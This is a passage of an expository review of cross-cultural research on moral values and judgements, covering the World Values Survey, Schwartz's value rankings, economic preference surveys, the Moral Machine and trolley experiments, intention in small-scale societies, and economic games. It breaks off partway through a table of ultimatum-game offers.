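Each national team in the World Values Survey chose its own way of reaching people. In South Korea, fieldworkers sampled in two stages across eight regions and left out Jeju Island, which has less than 1% of the population. In New Zealand, the team posted questionnaires to people drawn from the electoral roll. Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues also list telephone interviews and web forms in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*. These differences could matter for questions about sex and religion, because people may give a more respectable answer to an interviewer in person than on a form they fill in alone. Part of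 the gap between two countries could then come from the survey method.

To measure moral views, the researchers name an act, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, and ask respondents to rate it on a scale from never justifiable to always justifiable. They also ask which qualities children should learn at home, how important religion is, and how much people trust others.

### Two dimensions of national difference

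The political scientists Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel reduced these answers to two dimensions. They used ten indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people, and whether abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. They averaged each indicator within each country, then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among the averages. Two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variation between countries.

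The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) describes people in traditional societies as stressing family ties, deference to authority, national pride and absolute moral standards, and as rejecting divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People in secular-rational societies lean the other way on all of these. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom, tolerance and participation first. The same two dimensions emerged when the researchers added 23 countries to their original set.

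The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) plots countries on these two dimensions and says that human belief systems "boil down to" them. This claim is too strong, because Inglehart and Welzel averaged the responses within each country before they looked for dimensions, so the 70% applies only to differences between national averages. If those differences made up 10% of all the variation among individuals, the two dimensions would account for about 7% of it. The map is a good guide to how national averages differ, but it cannot show how much nationality matters to a person's views.

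The two dimensions may also be less separate than the map suggests. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed 40 questions from the same survey and again found two components were enough, accounting for 81% of the variation between nations. But the first component rose with both secular values and what Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The second was only weakly related to secular values.

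### Contested acts

Jackson and Medvedev rescaled all the answers to run from 0 to 1. For divorce and homosexuality, 0 means that everyone in a country answered "never justifiable" and 1 means that everyone answered "always justifiable". For obedience, the figure is the share of people who named it as an important quality in children.

| Question | Society | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
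| Divorce | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Divorce | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Homosexuality | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Obedience in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| Obedience in children | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |

The earlier figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first survey, and those for Canada and Hong Kong from about 2000. In the latest surveys, Australia and Pakistan differ by 0.59 on divorce, more than half the scale. In the model of everyday norms, the predicted gap between Sweden and Ethiopia, the two extremes, was less than a fifth of the scale. Australia and Pakistan therefore differ far more on divorce than any two societies in that model differ on the average everyday behaviour.

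Hong Kong's average of 0.44 for homosexuality may come from a sharply divided population. Pakistan's average of 0.15 for divorce leaves less room for such division, because most people must have answered near the bottom of the scale to produce an average that low.

The questionnaire also covers stealing property, taking bribes and a man beating his wife, and most people in nearly every country place these close to "never justifiable". This agreement is real, but it is partly due to the wording. "Stealing" already means taking something wrongfully, so a person who thinks it fair to take fruit from a rich man's orchard may not call it stealing. Two societies can therefore condemn stealing equally and still disagree about what counts as stealing. "Divorce" and "abortion", by contrast, name acts without judging them.

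### Have values moved apart?

Some theorists of modernisation expected countries to adopt similar values as they grew richer and more connected. Jackson and Medvedev tested this with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They calculated the standard deviation of the country averages for each of the 40 questions in each survey wave. A rising standard deviation means countries are moving apart on that question.

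Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. Between the first wave and the last, the standard deviation rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Divergence was strongest on questions that set individual freedom against obedience, and was not clearly related to how secular a question was.

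These percentages probably overstate the change. Far fewer countries took part in the early waves, so countries that joined later may account for some of the increase in variety. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. They measured each country's distance from the world median and found larger distances in both later decades than in the 1990s, but no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. The evidence is therefore strongest that countries moved apart around the turn of the century and that this divergence has since slowed. Averaged over all 40 questions, the divergence was also modest, with a standardised effect of 0.05 for time.

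Values in two countries can change in the same direction while the difference between them grows. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both Canada and Hong Kong, but faster in Canada, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on national cultures, describes an analysis in which Welzel found that emancipative values rose in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. He had to extrapolate some countries' scores back to years when they were not surveyed. *Emancipating Sexuality* found that the rise continued in the 2011–2014 survey wave. Jackson and Medvedev, however, report that these values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level on average in Asia and Africa. Views on children's obedience moved in opposite directions in Australia and Pakistan.

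Wealth alone does not explain the pattern. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong was about the same in 2000 and doubled in both by 2020. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer European countries held more distinctive values, but they found no significant relation between wealth and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa. Countries with similar incomes still tended to hold similar values throughout the period. Geography became more important as the values of neighbouring countries converged and those of distant regions diverged. The standardised association between nearness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh.

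Country averages moved further apart, but disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. The share of variation that lies between societies has therefore probably risen on topics such as homosexuality, although Jackson and Medvedev did not calculate it.

### A common order of abstract values

Psychologists who ask about values in general terms get very different results. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the importance people give to ten types of value. Respondents rated values such as honesty or wealth as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The study used at least roughly representative samples from 13 nations, together with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54. The average ranking of the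 ten types was nearly the same in all three groups.

| Type of value | Examples | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Honesty, helpfulness, loyalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Freedom, creativity | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | Equality, social justice | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Family security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Obedience, self-discipline | 5 | 5 | 6 |
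| Achievement | Success, ambition | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | A varied life, daring | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | Respect for tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Wealth, social power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An average ranking of values could hide disagreement between countries, so Schwartz and Bardi compared each sample with the average of the others in its group. The median correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Benevolence comes first nearly everywhere, so we learn little about a country from the fact that it ranks benevolence first. Schwartz and Bardi recommend describing a culture by how it differs from the common ranking.

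These correlations allow more disagreement than they seem to. Suppose a society ranked values in the teachers' average order, except that it moved conformity from fifth place to first. It would then put obedience before honesty and freedom, which is a considerable moral difference, yet its rank correlation with the average order would still be 0.88. That is the median for the teacher samples, so about half of them differed from the average order at least as much as this invented society does. The researchers also adjusted every sample to have the same overall mean, so their result concerns the order of values and not how important people rated them.

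Moving conformity to first place gives an order close to the one found in Africa. Every black African sample of teachers or students rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. African samples correlated with the common order at only 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but with one another at 0.92 and 0.94. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. People in a few of these samples seem to have struggled with such an abstract task, since their answers did not separate all ten types of value. But careless or confused answers would have lowered the agreement among African samples too, so the different order is probably real.

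The 13 national samples could not have revealed it. South Africa was the only African country among them, and its sample consisted of employed white people in one town. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai. The broader evidence for a common order therefore depends on teachers and students, who have more schooling than most people in their countries.

Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the common order reflects what groups need to survive. In their account, cooperation within families and other close groups matters most, so parents everywhere teach honesty and helpfulness early. Groups also need people who solve problems and work hard, which favours self-direction, and they must allow members some pleasure. This explanation fits the African order less well, because people there give self-direction so little weight.

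A decade later, Fischer and Schwartz's *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011) examined how much people's values differ by country. They used three datasets with different questionnaires: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries and concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. Values linked to autonomy, relatedness and competence were important everywhere. They also ruled out answering habits and the reference-group effect as explanations.

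*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) puts the average share of variation in values that lies between countries at 2–12%. Such a low share does not imply agreement, because it also reflects how much people within each country disagree.

Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values looked like a good measure of culture as something members of a society share. Conformity also set Schwartz and Bardi's African samples apart, and children's obedience is among the questions on which Jackson and Medvedev found the greatest divergence. In three analyses with different questions and samples, societies thus differed most over how far individuals should give way to the group, although two of the analyses drew partly on the same World Values Survey data.

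### Six economic preferences in 76 countries

People can rate honesty as important without giving anything up for it. Economists prefer to watch people choose between options, ideally with real money, but paying tens of thousands of people around the world would be very expensive. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) instead used paid experiments to choose survey questions. They ran the experiments in Germany and asked the same participants a wide range of questions. For each preference, they kept the combination of questions that best predicted participants' choices in the experiments. The resulting Global Preference Survey has 12 questions, and interviewers can complete it in under eight minutes.

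The polling company Gallup put these questions to 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, after testing them in 22 countries. The samples were nationally representative, with a median size of 1,000 people, and the 76 countries hold about 90% of the world's population. The researchers scaled all sums of money to the median household income in each country.

The questions cover six traits:

- Patience is the willingness to wait for a larger reward. Respondents choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. The later payment rises or falls after each answer, so that five choices home in on the amount that would make waiting worthwhile.
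- Risk taking works similarly, with choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning a larger amount or nothing.
- Positive reciprocity is the readiness to return a favour. Respondents choose a thank-you present for a stranger who has helped them when they were lost.
- Negative reciprocity is the readiness to take revenge or punish unfairness, even at a cost.
- Altruism is giving without expecting a return. Respondents say how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or the local equivalent, they would donate.
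- Trust is the belief that other people have the best intentions. The researchers acknowledge that this is at least partly a belief and not a preference.

The measures of patience, risk taking, positive reciprocity and altruism each combine a concrete scenario like these with a general self-rating. Those of negative reciprocity and trust use only self-ratings.

The highest and lowest country averages differed by at least one standard deviation on every trait. The ten most patient populations were all in Western Europe or the richer English-speaking countries, while the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. For each trait, Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries, and between 78% and 83% of the pairs differed significantly.

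Differences within countries were nonetheless much larger. The table gives the between-country share for each trait. The last column roughly corrects this share for random error by dividing it by 0.55, because when people answer questions of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6.

| Trait | Weight of the concrete scenario | Between-country share | Corrected share |
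|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 71% | 13.5% | 25% |
| Altruism | 64% | 12.3% | 22% |
| Positive reciprocity | 52% | 12.0% | 22% |
| Risk taking | 47% | 9.0% | 16% |
| Trust | 0% | 8.2% | 15% |
| Negative reciprocity | 0% | 7.0% | 13% |

Even under a very pessimistic assumption about noise (a correlation of 0.33), the share for patience would rise only to about 41%. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is at most 50% for any trait.

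Four fifths of country pairs differ significantly, even though countries account for so little of the variation, because the samples are large. With 1,000 people in each country, a gap of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation is statistically significant, but a gap that small is almost useless for predicting an individual's preferences. Larger gaps are more useful, but still limited. Average patience was 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 0.16 below it in sub-Saharan Africa. If patience is normally distributed, a random person from the first group is more patient than a random person from the second about three quarters of the time.

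The table also shows that the more a measure relies on a concrete scenario, the higher its between-country share, which may be a product of the method. The reference-group effect would produce this pattern. People who rate their own vengefulness may compare themselves with their neighbours, which hides differences between countries, but they have no reason to do so when choosing between two payments. The scenarios could also exaggerate national differences, for instance if people in some countries doubt that anyone would really pay them in a year's time. With only six traits, the pattern may just as easily be due to chance.

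Another concern is that Falk and colleagues chose and weighted their questions using experiments only in Germany, a wealthy Western country. A question that predicts Germans' choices for real money might not predict Ghanaians' choices. The best reply is that the answers track behaviour in almost every country surveyed. Patient people save more, risk-takers are more often self-employed, and people who score high on altruism and reciprocity donate and volunteer more.

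Societies also resemble one another in how preferences differ between men and women, though only for some preferences. Women were more risk-averse than men in 95% of countries. They were less patient than men overall, but in only 68% of individual countries, and the difference was statistically significant in fewer than a third. A researcher who studied only one country could easily mistake the difference in patience for a universal one.

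### How shared values lead to different verdicts

Abstract values rank in nearly the same order across most of the world, but judgments of divorce and homosexuality differ greatly. These findings can both be correct because a person's values are only one of many influences on how they judge an act.

People can hold the same value but connect it with different conduct. Hanel and colleagues note that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In most European countries, people who care more about equality in general also care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relation is slightly negative. A survey that measured only support for equality in general would have missed this difference.

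Hanel and colleagues studied this step with 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants described situations in which a given value mattered, who was involved and what they did. Answers varied widely within each country, but there were also several clear differences between countries in the behaviour people associated with a value. In a second study, 677 participants read examples of behaviour and identified the value each one expressed. They could do this even when the example had come only from people in another country. The participants therefore understood the value words in similar ways but thought of different examples. All the samples came from universities, so the differences between countries may be larger among people whose education is less similar.

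A broad word can also cover two different principles. Fairness can mean equality or proportionality, so two people who both value it may disagree about who should get a bonus. Atari and colleagues separated the two in *Morality beyond the WEIRD*. They also found that the connections among moral concerns varied between populations, as did which concerns were central.

People who agree on what their values mean and rank them in the same order can still reach opposite judgements when they weigh those values against one another, because the ranking does not fix how much each value matters. Suppose that two societies rate self-direction and tradition on Schwartz's scale. Society A rates them 5.0 and 3.0, and society B rates them 4.8 and 4.0, so both put self-direction first. Suppose also that people judge divorce by how far it serves self-direction and how far it damages tradition, and that the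 damage counts one and a half times as much. Society A then mildly approves of divorce (5.0 − 4.5 = +0.5), while society B clearly disapproves (4.8 − 6.0 = −1.2). The one-point difference in how they rate tradition is enough to reverse the judgement.

Value ratings are an equally uncertain guide to choices. Falk and colleagues compared their measures with the nearest questions in the World Values Survey. The two surveys' measures of trust correlated at 0.49 across 60 countries. But the share of people who thought that children should learn thrift was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with the population's patience, measured as willingness to wait for a larger payment. The thrift question is about bringing up children and the patience question is about one's own money, so the answers need not agree.

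## Experiments with moral dilemmas and accidental harm

In dilemma experiments, participants choose which of two harms to allow. Their answers show how they weigh conflicting concerns, which ratings of values do not show. Experimenters can also change one detail of a story at a time, such as whether a death was accidental, and test whether that detail matters to people in different societies.

### How the Moral Machine worked

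The largest experiment of this kind was an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made between June 2016 and December 2017. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another. Participants saw a picture of each outcome and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?"

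Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and each of the other 12 compared groups that differed in one main respect: sex, age, physical fitness, social status, number, or species (people against pets). The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million dilemmas were possible.

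Varying these attributes at random allowed the researchers to separate their effects. If the children in the game had crossed legally more often than the old people, an apparent preference for children might have been a preference for the law-abiding. Because the software assigned legality at random, both groups crossed legally equally often on average. The researchers could then calculate each attribute's average marginal component effect, which is the probability that participants spare characters with the attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over the other features of the scene. For age, the effect was 0.49. Since one group always dies, participants must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

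Like an average rating, this figure can hide disagreement. It could mean that everyone spares the young in about three cases out of four, or that 49% of people always spare them while the rest ignore age.

### A shared direction with different strengths

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over large people, executives over homeless people, and pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers.

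The direction of these preferences was widely shared. Nearly half a million participants gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and splitting them by any of these never reversed a preference. Male participants, for example, favoured female characters, though less strongly than female participants did. People in nearly all countries also favoured female characters.

But two countries can share a preference and differ greatly in how strongly they hold it. The country estimates that Awad and colleagues plot for sparing higher-status characters range from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which means that people spare the higher-status group in about 60% of dilemmas at the low end and 75% at the high end. As with values, such differences can lead countries to opposite verdicts when preferences conflict, for example over whether to save one child or two pensioners.

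To see which countries resembled one another, the researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped them by their nine effects. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
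- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and some territories with a history of French rule or influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Countries in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, but favoured people over pets less strongly than the others did. The clusters hardly differed in their weak preference for pedestrians over passengers or their moderate preference for people crossing legally.

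The clusters can easily make countries seem to disagree more than they do. Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised each effect, so a preference on which countries barely differ counted as much as one on which they differ greatly. The clusters show how countries depart from the world average, so a country whose preference for the young is far below average can still clearly favour them.

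The differences between countries also correlated with other national traits, at between 0.29 and 0.50. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people in more collectivistic ones had a weaker preference for saving the young. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of jaywalkers. People in countries with greater income inequality favoured higher-status characters more. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects for health and survival.

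### What the game left out

The participants found the website themselves instead of being sampled from a population. Most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by sex, age, income and education, and the order and direction of the effects stayed the same, apart from the very weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting cannot account for the views of people who would never visit such a site. The researchers also argue that their sample resembles the likely first buyers of driverless cars. That matters to manufacturers, but the cars will also share the road with pedestrians who have no interest in buying one.

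Another objection is that participants had to choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue from several studies with a revised format that the trolley-like design produced the apparent wish to treat human lives unequally. Someone who thinks a victim's sex shouldn't matter had no way to say so. Forcing a choice can make a faint inclination look like a policy, but it doesn't create a preference from nothing, since people who ignored sex would have spared men and women equally often. Awad and colleagues point out that participants could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on, though few people may think of doing so in a game about comparing victims. The objection hardly weakens the evidence for a preference for saving more lives, because people who value all lives equally also have a reason to save the larger number.

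The dilemmas were also unrealistic because participants knew for certain who would die, and who was a doctor, an executive or a criminal. No car could reliably detect a pedestrian's occupation or criminal record in the moment before a crash. The researchers accept that such certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. Answers about social status are therefore better evidence of whom people value than of how they want a car to behave.

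A car may need to ignore some attributes even if it can detect them. In 2017, a German government commission proposed prohibiting distinctions by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong preference for saving children. Awad and colleagues say regulators should expect to have to explain themselves if a car sacrifices a child, but do not claim that regulators must follow public opinion. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, they add that preferences may change once cars make such decisions and real people die.

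### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The same website also offered three versions of a much older puzzle, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Participants decided what a man standing nearby should do. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

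| Scenario | What the man can do | Does the victim's body stop the trolley? | Does he use physical force? | Average share choosing sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley to a side track where one person stands | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that loops back towards the five, where one person stands | Yes | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge into its path | Yes | Yes | 51% |

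In all 42 countries, people chose sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. An earlier project in 19 countries had found the same order less clearly. In 17 of those countries, participants favoured sacrifice more in Switch than in Loop, and the difference was significant in 11. The other two countries had small samples, and their differences could easily be due to chance.

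The level of approval varied much more. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person, while China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern countries, so studies that compared only these countries probably overstated the gap between East and West. Asian countries also differed greatly from one another. The gap between Switch and Loop was similar in all the countries with large samples, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied, which suggests that culture strongly influences judgements of the push. The average for the push was 51%, so even moderate variation means that most people would push in some countries and most would refuse in others. As with ratings of everyday behaviour, countries agree on which act is worse but not on whether it is acceptable.

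Awad and colleagues linked approval of such sacrifices to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Previous research, all in Western countries, had found that people who endorse these sacrifices seem less trustworthy. The researchers reasoned that seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing the view or even holding it. The opposite pattern was also plausible, since people who can choose their friends freely may compete harder to seem trustworthy. In the 23 countries with data, approval of sacrifice tended to be higher where relational mobility was higher, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. These associations remained after controlling for individualism, national income and religiosity.

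Asian countries accounted for most of this result. Among those countries alone, the correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, but the reported significance levels are consistent with a sample of only six countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua. This is hard to reconcile with the theory if people in such communities have few chances to change their companions.

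Self-selection is a problem here as well. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Approval of the push has risen over recent decades and reaches 45–60% among people born after 1990, so the average of 51% may partly reflect the participants' youth. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody has put these questions to representative samples in so many countries. They also think that an order found everywhere probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The same order could result from a shared norm if every society taught its children not to use physical force on others.

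Psychologists also disagree about whether answers to trolley problems predict conduct. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets compared hypothetical judgements with behaviour in a real dilemma, and Plunkett and Greene replied that Bostyn and colleagues had misunderstood what trolley problems are useful for. Awad and colleagues suggest that the systematic link between countries' answers and their other traits is relevant to this debate. The link makes the answers look less arbitrary, but a correlation between national averages cannot show what any individual would do in a real dilemma. Whether answers predict conduct matters less for the Moral Machine, because its participants were judging what a car should do, not predicting their own behaviour.

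### Physical force and intention

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man uses physical force, and the victim's death is his means of saving the five rather than a side effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes an earlier experiment that separated these two factors with modified scenarios. For example, dropping someone in front of the trolley through a trapdoor uses the person's death as a means without anyone pushing. Participants found harm least acceptable when it was both intended and caused by physical force.

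*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), by Bago and colleagues, tested how physical force and intention affect moral judgements in 45 countries, grouped into the Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Physical force made harm less acceptable in all three. In the Western cluster, force had a larger effect when the harm was intended, as in the earlier research. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, this combined effect appeared or disappeared depending on which participants the researchers excluded, so the evidence there is inconclusive.

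The objection to physical force is therefore better established across cultures than the effect of combining force with intention. Bago and colleagues also found no strong association between a country's individualism or collectivism and its participants' answers. This casts some doubt on individualism as a general explanation of sacrificial judgements, although individualism was moderately related to the preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine.

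### When the harm is an accident

In trolley problems the person acting always knows that someone will die, but in daily life people more often have to judge accidental harm. Most Western research suggests that people blame others less for accidents than for deliberate acts, and many psychologists took this to be universal. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or horticulturalists, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

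Each participant heard four short stories about a man who hit someone, took someone else's bag, poisoned a water supply or ate forbidden food. In some versions he acted deliberately, and in others by accident or mistake, for instance by picking up a stranger's bag that looked like his own. Other versions did not mention his intention but gave him a reason to do the act, such as a bag full of expensive things, or a reason not to, such as a bag with nothing of value. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

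The odds of a harsher judgement were 5 times higher when the act was deliberate or motivated. If half of the participants judged an accident to be at least "bad", about 83% would judge the same act that way if it were done on purpose. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for eating forbidden food, where the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Intention had the largest effects on judgements in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Yasawans or the Himba. For theft and poisoning, it made little or no difference to the judgements of the Hadza, the Himba or the Yasawans. In more typical societies, according to the statistical model, intention would multiply the odds of a harsher judgement by between about 3 (one standard deviation below the average) and about 8 (one standard deviation above it). Most societies therefore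 judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, but the size of the difference varies widely.

The cases where the effect disappeared are based on few answers. With about 32 people per society, only about 16 judged the deliberate or motivated version of any one act, and about 16 others judged the accidental or unmotivated version. A real difference can easily go undetected in samples this small.

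Barrett and colleagues also asked what could excuse a man who hit someone on purpose. People in every society judged the act much less harshly if he did it in self-defence or out of necessity, such as to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but no excuse on Yasawa. No society excused him for sincerely believing that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. The researchers concluded that people everywhere take account of some reasons for action, but that which reasons count varies by society and by offence.

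### Are some societies indifferent to intention?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the Yasawan answers showed anything about morality. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), he noted that Yasawans had judged all four acts equally mildly, and suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. He also objected that the theft in the story took place between strangers, while Yasawan villagers nearly all know one another and consider it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a neighbour. Clark Barrett replied that different interpretations of the stories might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation, but defended the study for providing systematic data that others could explain later.

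Two results count against Sperber's suggestion about the scale. First, Yasawans used the scale to distinguish self-defence and necessity from ordinary assault. Second, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) summarises a separate study in which McNamara and colleagues found that indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Prompting participants to focus on thoughts affected the Yasawans more than the other groups, so they can readily take intentions into account but may not do so by default. Some Pacific societies, including those in Yasawa's region, have norms against speculating about what others think.

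Barrett and Saxe nevertheless argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts and ignore them in others, and they reject the idea that some societies care less about intentions overall. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, give an example from Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related, and everyone must help to repair the damage. But if someone breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, the same people expect an apology and a replacement, while deliberate damage leads to a village assembly and a punitive fine.

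The same act can also seem more careless in one place than in another. Where water is scarce, people may think nobody should put anything into a shared supply, and so blame a man who believed the substance was safe. They would then disagree with people in Los Angeles about what counts as reasonable care, but not about whether an honest mistake is an excuse.

Some of the apparent indifference to intention may arise because people can demand compensation for an accident without thinking that the person who caused it did wrong. In 16 of 38 societies with relevant records, Curtin and colleagues found rules that impose the same punishment or compensation whether or not the harm was intended, typically for killings. American law has similar rules. The owner of a wild animal must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was, and Americans without legal training agree that accident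 victims should receive compensation even when nobody meant any harm. Participants in the ten-society study answered questions about punishment but not compensation, so those who wanted only compensation could not say so.

The variation in that study only partly supports Barrett and Saxe's argument. They stress that differences in how societies judged particular acts were more than twice as large as differences in the average effect of intention. But the larger figure reflects how bad people in each society thought theft or poisoning was, whatever the man intended. How much intention mattered varied about as much between societies (variance 0.26) as between acts (0.25). The effect of intention therefore depended on context about as much as on society.

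Kinship may account for some of the remaining difference between societies. Curtin and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people in societies with tighter kinship excused accidents and mistakes less. Families in these societies often share responsibility for a member's offence, so relatives may be held responsible for something they knew nothing about. Barrett and Saxe point out that American courts also hold companies liable for injuries that no employee intended or could have foreseen.

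## Money games and lost-wallet experiments

In money games, participants divide a sum of money, keep it or spend it on punishing others. Their choices have a real cost, unlike answers to survey questions about altruism and reciprocity.

### Four games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, such as $20 out of $100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the remaining $80. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible.

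The dictator game is the same except that the second player cannot refuse the offer, so a selfish first player would give nothing.

The third-party punishment game adds an observer. The first player divides $100 with a second player, while the observer receives $50 and may spend $10 of it to take $30 from the first player. If the first player keeps $90 and the observer punishes, the three players end up with $60, $10 and $40. Without punishment, they end up with $90, $10 and $50. A selfish observer would never pay to punish, so a selfish first player would give nothing.

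In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common project. In one version, four people start with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each person earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three people contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the fourth earns 44. A selfish player would contribute nothing, whatever the others did, because each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the person who gave it up.

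Most early players were university students, who were far from selfish by these standards. In the ultimatum game, they typically offered 40–45% and rejected offers of 20% about half the time. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta behaved much alike, which suggested that people everywhere might play this way. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga, who grow crops in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers there offered 26% on average, and responders rejected just one offer.

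### Offers in 15 small-scale societies

To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, a group of economists and anthropologists ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, horticulturalists, herders and farmers. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports ultimatum games between 564 pairs of players. Each pair played once, anonymously, for a stake of at least a day's local wages. The table shows nine of the societies.

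| Society | Average offer | Rejected offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20* |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
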